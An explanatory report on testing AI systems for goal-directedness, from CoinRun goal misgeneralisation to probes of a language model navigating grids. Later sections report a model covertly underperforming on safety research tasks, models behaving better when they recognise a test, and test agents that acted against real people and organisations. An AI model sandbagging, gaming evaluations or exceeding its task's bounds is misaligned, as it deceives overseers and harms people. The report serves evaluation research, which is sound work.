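*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. A system that stops working in the new situation has a capability failure instead.

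Their best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran to the end of the level without getting the coin.

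No record of the training levels could have predicted this, because at least three goals fit the record perfectly. The researchers separated them by changing the levels:

| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the goal is to move right | What the network did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
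| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| End wall that the player can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall | Went through all 114 times that it reached the wall |

Only "move right" fits the network's behaviour after both changes, although a goal that nobody has thought of might fit just as well. The network didn't ignore the coin completely. It missed the coin somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for a player who couldn't see it.

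The network was an actor-critic system whose two parts had learned different things. The critic forecast the most reward when the player was touching the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference to its forecasts. The actor continued through the wall into places where the critic forecast less reward. Even a complete description of the critic's forecasts would therefore have given the wrong prediction of the actor's behaviour.

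These experiments are a weak form of the second kind of test, which changes the world and looks for a response. They are weak because the network had stopped learning and could not adapt to the coin's new position. In a stronger version, the researchers changed the training levels and trained new networks. Networks trained with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels were much more likely to go for it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result, in which networks trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. An experiment on the training process would therefore identify the coin as the goal, as the earlier discussion of frozen policies predicted.

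### Colours, corners and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in mazes. A network trained with the cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner when they moved the cheese. When they varied the cheese's position in training within a region around the corner, the network kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In another maze, researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training didn't establish whether colour or shape mattered, so the network's goal was "wrong" only in the sense that the designers had intended it to seek the line.

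In a third environment, the network earned rewards only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it didn't need the extra ones. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

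Different training objectives may make networks less prone to goal misgeneralisation. Standard training maximises average reward, so rare situations have little effect on it. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, a network that ignores it in that level loses at most 0.1% of the available reward. An alternative is to minimise the largest expected *regret*, the gap between the reward a system gets and the best it could have got. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to maximising average reward, but not when it comes close to minimising the largest expected regret. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more resistant to goal misgeneralisation than standard training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find a policy that minimised the largest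 regret.

### The agent-or-device test on constructed paths

Langosco and colleagues also used the third kind of test, which checks whether a goal predicts recorded actions. They formally defined a policy as misgeneralising its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment while Orseau and colleagues' test favours "agent" over "device". They checked this definition on four types of path through a 20-by-20 grid. As before, lower scores mean better explanations.

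| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's usual place, and the goal is there | 20.8 | 5.7 | Over 99.9% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | Over 99.9% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | Over 99.9% |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar starting point | 69 | 72 | 7% |

The test distinguishes a system that heads for the wrong place from one that is lost. But the researchers generated these paths with simple rules that imitate what a trained network might do, rather than taking them from trained networks. In the last row, "device" wins only by default, as it did for the random path in the original experiments, because guessing each of the fifty moves at random from four directions would give a loss of 69.3.

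Langosco and colleagues regard the definition as limited in practice because sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in large environments. Nobody could list every goal the CoinRun network might have had.

### Policies that suit many sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid having to list the goals. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to choose the policy at random. The other is to choose a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for that reward. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio

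G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Suppose a world has two places, A and B, and in each the system can either stay or move to the other. There are four possible policies. If the rewards at A and B are random, the best policy is to go to the better place and stay there. "Stay at A, leave B" and "leave A, stay at B" are each optimal half of the time. Each has a 1 in 4 chance of being chosen at random, so each scores ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. "Always stay" and "always move" are never optimal, so they score 0.

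Calculating these probabilities is impractical in larger worlds, so Xu and Rivera generate many policies by both methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward, the score is p/(1 − p). In the example, p is ⅔ for the two optimal policies, which again gives a score of 2.

Another version uses *sparse* reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places. These are simpler to describe, so they are less likely to be contrived to fit a policy. They also favour policies that look several steps ahead, because the nearest reward may be far away.

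The method belongs to the third kind of test because it checks whether goals account for a policy. Xu and Rivera first tried it on 10,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that came from rewards were less likely to stay, and they tended to pass through states from which many others could be reached. This agrees with earlier theoretical work by Turner and colleagues, which found that optimal policies tend to keep options open. The same classifiers could not reliably distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. In worlds with a less regular structure, almost every policy was about equally likely to be optimal for some random reward, so there was very little to detect.

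The next environment was a simulated taxi with 500 states and six actions. Classifiers learned to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have lowered the policy's score, but the score stayed about the same. It also stayed the same when they altered the actions in a way that preserved only where the taxi stayed still. The classifiers had probably learned to measure how often the taxi stays still, and Xu and Rivera describe the taxi results as inconclusive.

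Their experiment on a language model is further removed from the definition. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token in each text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. They then ran a classifier on the copies' internal activity. It correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems, with the one-token copies as the most "sparse", followed by the ten-token copies and then those trained on every token.

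This shows that the training method leaves a recognisable trace inside a network, but not that the one-token copies were more goal-directed, because a model that learns from fewer tokens is still learning to predict text. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up peculiarities of their training process. They propose testing such classifiers on networks trained in many more ways, with help from interpretability methods, and eventually adding goal-directedness to the evaluations of potentially dangerous models.

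### Language models that hold a goal in their instructions

A language model can receive a goal in plain words, which allows a simpler approach. Researchers can state the goal and measure how fully the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* does this with the measure from the previous section that separates ability from effort:

score = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

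The tasks involve simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so a good estimate takes several. To measure the model's capability, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

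Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm. If the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model averages 16.5 cm, the model's score is 1.5/2 = 0.75.

Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build such towers while 20% of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out a score of 1 for them.

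The shortfall often arose because the models measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when the height was part of a larger task than when finding the height was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

More capable models did not always score higher. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they received lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even the encouraged model did not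 fully use its abilities.

These results come from the third kind of test, although the tests here score outcomes rather than individual actions. They have two main weaknesses. First, a model might do each part of a task well but not know how to combine the parts, which would look like a lack of effort. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found this was rare, though in three of the tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Second, a model may have scored low because it was also pursuing a goal that competed with the stated one, such as keeping its answers short, which developers often train models to do.

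All eight models the study tested are now well behind the best available. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they kept inventing the environment's replies. Its scores therefore can't be used to judge how goal-directed current models are.

### Behaviour compared with decoded maps

Arghal and colleagues tested a network's behaviour and also examined its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text version of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from completely open to maze-like. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 67% on the most maze-like.

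The researchers then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. This check is a small version of the second kind of test, because it rules out a few crude alternatives to the stated goal, such as having learned "move right".

Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. This behaviour resembles that of the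 earlier keys-and-chests network, though here the goal was in the model's instructions and the distraction was much weaker.

To see whether the model's mistakes came from a poor grasp of the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. They typically placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but often missed walls. The researchers then checked each move against the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, so these moves may have been sensible given an inaccurate representation of the grid.

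That figure probably overstates how well the map explains the model's moves. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so many moves would look right by chance even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. The map also explained the model's overall behaviour slightly worse than the real grid did.

Probes could also predict the model's next move, with 66% accuracy after the model had finished reasoning and 42% before, compared with 25% by chance. Before the model reasoned, they predicted its next five moves exactly in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. The model therefore held some information about a plan, although the probes could not recover most of it.

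A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues tested for this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had decoded the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain other points in the text. The decoded maps are consistent with goal-directed behaviour, but there is no proof yet that they guide it.

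### The tests that nobody ran

None of these studies compared the entropy of outcomes with a blind baseline, and none worked out a mechanised causal graph for a large network. Arghal and colleagues did measure the entropy of the model's moves, which rose on harder grids. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that deep neural networks might help their MEG algorithms scale up, but their own experiments were small. The evidence about large networks therefore comes mostly from recording their behaviour, with some from changing the task and decoding internal activity.

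This evidence is limited because recorded behaviour is informative only if the system behaves normally while being recorded. Investigators have two reasons to doubt that recent language models do.

### Models that hold back

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work than it could, without saying so. The central result, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, was that the model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matching tasks presented as AI capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such gap.

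*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's researchers compared pairs of tasks with identical technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation. Leaving out the runs in which the model openly refused reduced the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5. The gap almost disappeared when they also left out every run in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and considered excessive caution the simplest explanation.

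Whatever the cause, such behaviour can distort test results in more than one way. Suppose a model could complete 16% of the items but completes 10%, and random answers would complete none. An investigator who knows the model's ability will give it an effort score of 10/16, or about 0.63. But if the model also holds back in the tests that measure its ability, the investigator will conclude that 10% is the best it can do and give it a score of 1, so it will appear less able than it is but fully committed.

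MEG has a related difficulty, since it can give a mouse that holds back the same score as one with a poor sense of smell. Certified information is safer in that a system can't make its actions appear to carry information they lack, because the theorem gives a minimum. The system can still lower the figure by holding back. For all these measures, a low score from a system that may be holding back is weak evidence of what it would do if it tried.

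OpenAI's matched tasks show how an investigator can detect the problem. The 10% result alone would have looked like a limit on the model's ability. It was evidence of something else only because the result changed when the researchers described the same work differently.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and never takes the action in those. The measured rate will be 1%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, even if its behaviour in real use is the same.

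Agents in a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes. In October 2026, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which replayed the situation with newer models. These models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. They may be better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

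OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method that cut the o3 model's rate of withholding or distorting relevant information from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warned that such results might be partly due to models' growing ability to recognise when they are being evaluated.

Test awareness seems to be a growing problem. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened the evidence from its own tests of the model. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports even more signs of awareness. Counting such remarks may underestimate awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

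Tests that change the environment can also be confounded. An investigator who moves the coin wants to know how the system responds to the coin's position. If the change is so artificial that the system recognises an experiment, it may be responding to the experiment instead, because the investigator has changed both the coin's position and whether the system thinks it is being tested.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used scenarios that the models they tested could not reliably tell from real deployment. An investigator can check this by showing a model a mix of test and real records and asking it which are which. The check has to be repeated for every new model, because a newer model may recognise a test that an earlier one did not.

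## Six small systems judged by all three kinds of test

The mouse-and-cheese world is small enough to apply all three kinds of test by hand. Certified information is calculated from the spread of outcomes, and MEG from the record of actions. The adaptation test is whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Scores below are in bits, so a perfect cheese-follower has a MEG of 1 bit instead of 0.69 nats.

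Except where noted, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it. The initial state is the cheese's side, and the final state is whether the mouse gets the cheese. Using the mouse's final position instead would hide its success. A mouse that always gets the cheese ends up on each side half the time, so its final position is as uncertain as the cheese's initial position.

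A blind mouse can't reduce entropy in this world, so the blind baseline is zero. If the mouse always steps left, it gets the cheese exactly when the cheese is on the left, so its success is as uncertain as the cheese's position. The baseline is also zero for Touchette and Lloyd's switch, which a controller can only flip or leave alone.

### The 80% cheese-follower

This mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. The entropy of its success is

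−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits.

The cheese's position has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mouse reduces entropy by 0.278 bits. The baseline is zero, so the certified information is also 0.278 bits.

The mouse's MEG of 0.19 nats, or 0.278 bits, equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's moves. The mouse goes left and right equally often, so an observer who can't see the cheese has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next move, while one who can see it has 0.722 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

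All these calculations subtract 0.722 from 1, but the 1 is a different quantity each time. It is the uncertainty about the cheese, the uncertainty about the mouse's move, or the logarithm of the number of moves available. They are equal only because the example is so symmetrical. The scores separate if the cheese is usually on one side, or if the mouse follows it better on one side:

| Mouse | Certified information | Actual mutual information | MEG |
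|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cheese 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| The same mouse, with the cheese on the right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.105 | 0.278 |
| Always follows cheese on the left, but follows it only 60% of the time on the right | 0.278 | 0.396 | 0.278 |

When the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the entropy of its position is 0.469 bits. The entropy of the mouse's success is still 0.722 bits, so entropy rises and nothing follows from the theorem. MEG doesn't change, because the mouse is still four times as likely to step towards the cheese as away from it.

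The mouse in the last row also succeeds 80% of the time overall, so its entropy reduction and MEG match those of the even-handed follower, but its moves carry more information. Touchette and Lloyd proved that when every available action changes entropy by the same amount, a controller converts all its information into entropy reduction if and only if the outcome shares no information with the action. This mouse goes right only when the cheese is there, so a move to the right always succeeds. Its moves and its success share 0.118 bits, which is the difference between the 0.396 bits its moves carry and its entropy reduction of 0.278 bits.

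We can't tell from these numbers whether the mouse adapts, because an inborn habit and a learned one can leave the same record. Even if the mouse does learn, the theorem proved by Kenton and colleagues may not cover it, depending on why it makes mistakes. The theorem assumes that agents do as well as they can, so it covers a learner whose nose is wrong one time in five, but not one that occasionally wanders off for no reason.

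### A right-turner whose cheese is always on the right

Now suppose that a mouse always turns right, and the cheese is always on the right. The cheese's position is certain at the start and the mouse's success is certain at the end, so there is no entropy to reduce and the certified information is zero. This is correct, because the mouse doesn't use any information about the cheese. But its MEG is 1 bit, the maximum, because the goal of getting the cheese predicts every move, while a uniform guess is right only half the time.

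If somebody starts placing the cheese at random, the mouse will keep turning right and succeed half the time. Its MEG will fall to zero, although the mouse itself hasn't changed. The score depends on how often the cheese happens to be on the right:

| Cheese on the right | Success rate | MEG if the mouse can see the cheese | MEG if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.531 | 1 |
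| 80% | 80% | 0.278 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

When the cheese is on the right 80% of the time, a sighted right-turner has the same MEG as the 80% follower. They differ in certified information, which is 0.278 bits for the follower and zero for the right-turner in every row.

The last column differs because turning right is the single best policy for a mouse that can't see the cheese, as long as the cheese is on the right more than half the time. So the goal predicts the mouse's moves perfectly whether the cheese is on the right 80% of the time or only 51%. An investigator has to know which column applies, but a record of a mouse never reacting to the cheese doesn't show whether the mouse could see it.

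The adaptation test gives a clearer result. If the experimenter permanently moves the cheese to the left, a hard-wired mouse will keep turning right, while a hungry mouse that has learned to turn right will soon switch to turning left.

### A floor that sends every mouse to the same end

Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse down at random on the left or right of a floor that slopes steeply down to the right. The mouse slides to the right-hand end whichever way it steps. If the initial and final states are the mouse's positions, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, as much as it would for a mouse that followed cheese perfectly.

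As with the ball in the bowl, a blind policy does equally well, so the baseline is 1 bit and the certified information is zero. It stays at zero even if the mouse's steps carry information. If the mouse always scrambles towards the middle, it steps right when it starts on the left, and left when it starts on the right. Its steps then reveal exactly where it started but have no effect on where it finishes. Touchette and Lloyd pointed out in their first paper that a controller needs no information if it can use an action that merges different states.

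MEG is zero too, because no preference for one end over the other can predict steps that don't affect the result. The floor doesn't adapt either. If someone moves the cheese to the left end, the floor will still send mice to the right.

The verdict may be different for a hungry mouse on the same floor. Kenton and colleagues' procedure draws an arrow if the mouse's policy responds under any setting of the other mechanisms, and one possible setting is a level floor. Watching the mouse slide can't show whether it is an agent, but the experimenter can level the floor, find that the mouse goes to whichever end has the cheese, and conclude that it is.

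### A frozen follower with reversed motors

A trained network with frozen weights controls a robot mouse that always reaches the cheese. Somebody then rewires the motors so that a command to go left moves the robot right and vice versa, and the robot now misses the cheese every time.

The rewired robot fails as predictably as it used to succeed, so the entropy reduction is still 1 bit. For a fixed command, the rewiring only swaps the successful and failed trials, so the baseline is still zero and the certified information is still 1 bit. That figure is correct, because the network's commands share 1 bit with the cheese's position. Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its gain in entropy reduction over blind control, divided by the information it uses. The robot's efficiency is 100% before and after the rewiring. A sensor that is always wrong counts as perfect in their example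 for the same reason.

The usual, unsigned form of MEG also stays at 1 bit. The signed version, which is negative for a policy that does worse than random choice, falls from 1 bit to −1 bit. The goal-distribution theorem would also reveal the failure, because a policy that never succeeds has an infinite loss.

If the motors reverse only on some trials, at random, it matters whether the investigator records the network's commands or the robot's steps:

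| Trials with reversed motors | Success rate | Certified information | Signed MEG of the steps | Signed MEG of the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.278 | −0.278 | −1 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | −1 | −1 |

As the fault becomes more frequent, certified information falls to zero and then rises to its original value. The network sends the same commands throughout, but they are the best possible when the fault affects fewer than half of the trials and the worst possible when it affects more than half, so their score jumps from 1 to −1.

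The network does not adapt to the rewiring, but retraining with the reversed motors would produce a network that reaches the cheese again. Like the thermostat, the original network counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

### A follower that could sit still

A perfect cheese-follower's scores change if it is given a third option, sitting still, which never gets it any cheese. Its behaviour stays the same, because it never uses this option.

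A blind mouse that always sits still never gets the cheese, so its outcome is perfectly predictable. It reduces entropy from 1 bit to 0, as the follower does. The baseline therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the follower's certified information falls from 1 bit to 0. Letting the person stay at home instead of choosing an umbrella had the same effect on the theorem.

MEG moves in the opposite direction, rising from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits (1.10 nats). The follower's policy is still the single best one, but a uniform guess is now spread over three options.

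Scores for imperfect mice change even more in proportion. Suppose the 80% follower also gains the option of sitting still and never uses it. Stepping away and sitting still are equally bad for getting cheese, so the best prediction gives them a probability of 0.1 each. The mouse's score is then

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.1 + log₂ 3 = 0.663 bits,

more than twice its original score of 0.278. MacDermott and colleagues caution that MEG may depend on how finely an investigator divides up decisions and outcomes, and this is a simple example.

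With the extra option, seeking the cheese and avoiding it also no longer get the same unsigned score. A mouse that always steps away now scores 0.585 bits, compared with the follower's 1.585, because there are two ways to miss the cheese and the goal doesn't predict which one the mouse will use. A mouse that always sits still also scores 0.585 bits.

Whether the follower adapts still depends on whether it learns. With the third option, the experimenter can also test this by feeding the mouse only when it sits still, since a hungry mouse that can learn will then stop chasing the cheese.

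### An even randomiser in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two sides. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the mouse's version, an opponent hides the cheese on the left or right, and the mouse chooses a side without seeing where the cheese is. If either player favours one side, the other can exploit this, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probabilities.

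A mouse that plays this way succeeds half the time. The cheese's position and the mouse's success each have 1 bit of entropy, so the entropy reduction and the baseline are both zero, and the theorem certifies nothing. MEG is also zero, as it would be for any other policy. Every policy has the same average utility against an even opponent, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict what the mouse will do.

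The mouse might be playing skilfully, or it might just be choosing left or right with equal probability, whatever the opponent does. To find out, an experimenter can make the opponent consistently hide the cheese on the left 60% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and can learn will start going left every time and succeed in 60% of trials. Its MEG will rise to 1 bit, because going left is now the single best policy. Its certified information will remain zero, because it still doesn't know where the cheese is on any given trial. A mouse that chooses at random will still score zero on both measures.

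The experimenter has to keep the opponent's policy fixed during such tests. Suppose the cheese on the left becomes twice as large, and the opponent cares only whether the mouse finds the cheese. If the opponent still hides it equally often on each side, the mouse should always go left. But an opponent who can respond will hide it on the left only a third of the time. The mouse then expects the same amount of cheese from either side, since ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1.

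In the new equilibrium, the mouse still has to choose each side half the time, because any preference would let the opponent hide the cheese more successfully. An experimenter who watched only the mouse might conclude that it didn't care how much cheese it got. Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this mistake by changing one mechanism while holding all the others fixed, including the opponent's policy.

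### The results side by side

| System | Entropy reduction | Blind baseline | Certified information | Unsigned MEG | Does it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% follower | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.278 | Only if it learns |
| Hard-wired right-turner, cheese always on the right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Hard-wired right-turner, cheese placed at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Sloping floor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
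| Frozen follower with reversed motors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Only with retraining |
| Perfect follower that could sit still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.585 | Only if it learns |
| Even randomiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Only if it learns and wants to win |

The disagreements come from the baseline, the distribution of situations in the test, and the boundary that the investigator draws around the system.

### Different baselines

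The baseline explains why the sloping floor has a large entropy reduction but no certified information, and why the scores of the follower that could sit still changed in opposite directions. Certified information subtracts the most that any blind policy could achieve, and giving the mouse another option can never lower this figure. MEG subtracts the score of a uniform guess, which gets worse with every added option.

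Suppose we replaced MEG's uniform guess with one based on the mouse's habits, so that a mouse that goes right 70% of the time has a baseline prediction of 70% for going right. The score for a single decision would be the average of

log₂ π_m(d|s) − log₂ P(d),

where π_m is the prediction from the goal and P(d) is how often the mouse takes action d overall. If the goal predicts the policy exactly, this average is the mutual information between what the mouse observes and what it does. Otherwise it is lower.

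With this baseline, the follower scores 1 bit whether or not it can sit still. The bound for Maxwell's demon, which compares a system with a shuffled version of itself, also gives 1 bit in both cases. The right-turner whose cheese is always on the right scores zero, in agreement with the certified information. But a hungry mouse that has learned to turn right would also score zero, because the revised score measures how much the mouse uses what it sees, and a mouse can pursue a goal without looking.

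### Different distributions

The right-turner's MEG falls from 1 bit to 0 when the cheese moves, and the randomiser's can rise from 0 to 1 bit when the opponent changes. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations that arise, which depend partly on the system's own choices. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can therefore have very different scores.

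Suppose a mouse first chooses between two doors. Behind the left door are 100 trials with cheese placed at random, and behind the right door is a pen with no cheese, where the mouse makes 100 pointless moves. Two mice have policies that differ only in this first choice. Both would follow the cheese perfectly on every trial, but one goes left and the other goes right. If the goal is to get as much cheese as possible, the mouse that goes left scores 101 bits, while the one that goes right scores about 1 bit, or −1 if the score is signed.

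MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG under experimental changes to the world, but leave this to future work. In the mouse's world the calculation is easy. The table gives signed scores for three mice that can see the cheese, with the learner's scores taken after it has had time to adapt:

| World | Hard-wired right-turner | Fixed follower | Learner that wants cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
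| Cheese always on the right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese always on the left | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese placed at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese placed at random, steps reversed | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An investigator who tests only the first world can't tell the mice apart. Moving the cheese identifies the right-turner, but only reversing the effect of the steps distinguishes the fixed follower from the learner. A signed MEG score that stays high across many such changes provides much the same evidence as the adaptation test, and the score comes in degrees.

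### Different boundaries

The frozen robot adapts only if the investigator includes its training process in the system. This choice doesn't affect MEG or certified information, because they describe only the robot's current policy.

The investigator can also place the motors inside or outside the boundary. Suppose the robot can learn while it runs, and after the rewiring it starts sending the opposite commands and reaches the cheese again. If the investigator treats the commands as the decision, the motors belong to the environment. The rewiring is then a change in the environment, and the robot's policy has changed in response, which is evidence that the robot is an agent.

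If the investigator's model leaves out the commands, the steps are labelled as decisions instead. Kenton and colleagues note that their algorithm does this to any variables that a missing decision directly affects. The robot steps towards the cheese both before the rewiring and after relearning, so its policy now appears unchanged. A frozen robot's policy changes from stepping towards the cheese to stepping away. An investigator who took any change in policy as a sign of adaptation would therefore wrongly conclude that the frozen robot had adapted and the other had not. The error comes from treating the rewiring as a change to the world, when in this model it is a change to the robot itself.

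## What an investigator must supply before any test can run

Before running any of these tests, an investigator has to make several choices, such as whether to count a robot's motors as part of the robot. The investigator also needs data and, for some tests, a simulator or permission to change the system.

| Input | Certified information | Adaptation test | Agent-or-device test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
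| Variables | Starting and final states | Every relevant variable and its mechanism | What the system observes and does | Decisions, observations and targets |
| Boundary | Around the part whose entropy falls | Around whatever might adapt | Around whatever chooses the actions | Around whatever chooses the actions |
| Candidate goal | None | None | A weighted list of goals | A utility function or a set of targets |
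| Model of the world | The effects of every action | None, if the real system is available | A map for planning | A simulator that can run any policy |
| Permission to intervene | No | Yes, on every mechanism | No | Only inside the simulator |
| Access to training | No | Only if the system no longer learns | No | No |
| Data | Enough trials to estimate two entropies | Trials from every altered world, after the system has adapted | One record of actions | The policy, or a record of actions |
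| Main cost | Finding the baseline and estimating entropy | Letting the system relearn in each world | One planning run for each goal | A planning run for each value of β |

Every test needs more than a passive record, but the agent-or-device test needs little more. It requires a record of what the system observed and did, along with the lists of rules and goals. It also requires a map of the environment, because the best route to a goal, such as a balloon, depends on where the walls are. Certified information also works from records, provided the investigator knows what the available actions do.

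MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG's algorithms need a simulator but not a causal graph, so hidden common causes are not a problem. In very simple worlds, the investigator can do without the simulator. In the mouse's world, for example, a record of the mouse's moves is enough, because the investigator can work out from the rules what each step would have achieved.

The adaptation test needs experiments. Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available, and leave open when observational data could be used instead. Observational data that span a lasting change, such as a new tax, might sometimes be enough if nothing else changed at the same time.

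### Thousands of comparisons for one mouse

Algorithm 1 tests for arrows by changing one variable at a time while holding the rest fixed, so the work it requires depends on how many settings the variables have. The mouse on ice has six variables: its step, its position, whether it gets the cheese, and a mechanism for each. Suppose that the ordinary variables have two values each and that every mechanism is a deterministic rule. The step has no causes, so its rule is either "always left" or "always right". The position has four possible rules: match the step, be the opposite of the step, always be left, or always be right. There are also four possible rules for whether the mouse gets the cheese, given its position.

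The six variables have N = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations of values. If |V| is the number of values of V, the number of comparisons needed to find every arrow into V is at most

(N/|V|) × Σ (|W| − 1)/2,

where the sum is over all the other variables W. This gives 576 for each of the four variables with two values and 224 for each of the two with four values, so the total is 4 × 576 + 2 × 224 = 2,752. The algorithm may need fewer, because it stops checking for an arrow once it finds a difference. Working out which arrows are terminal takes at most 52 more.

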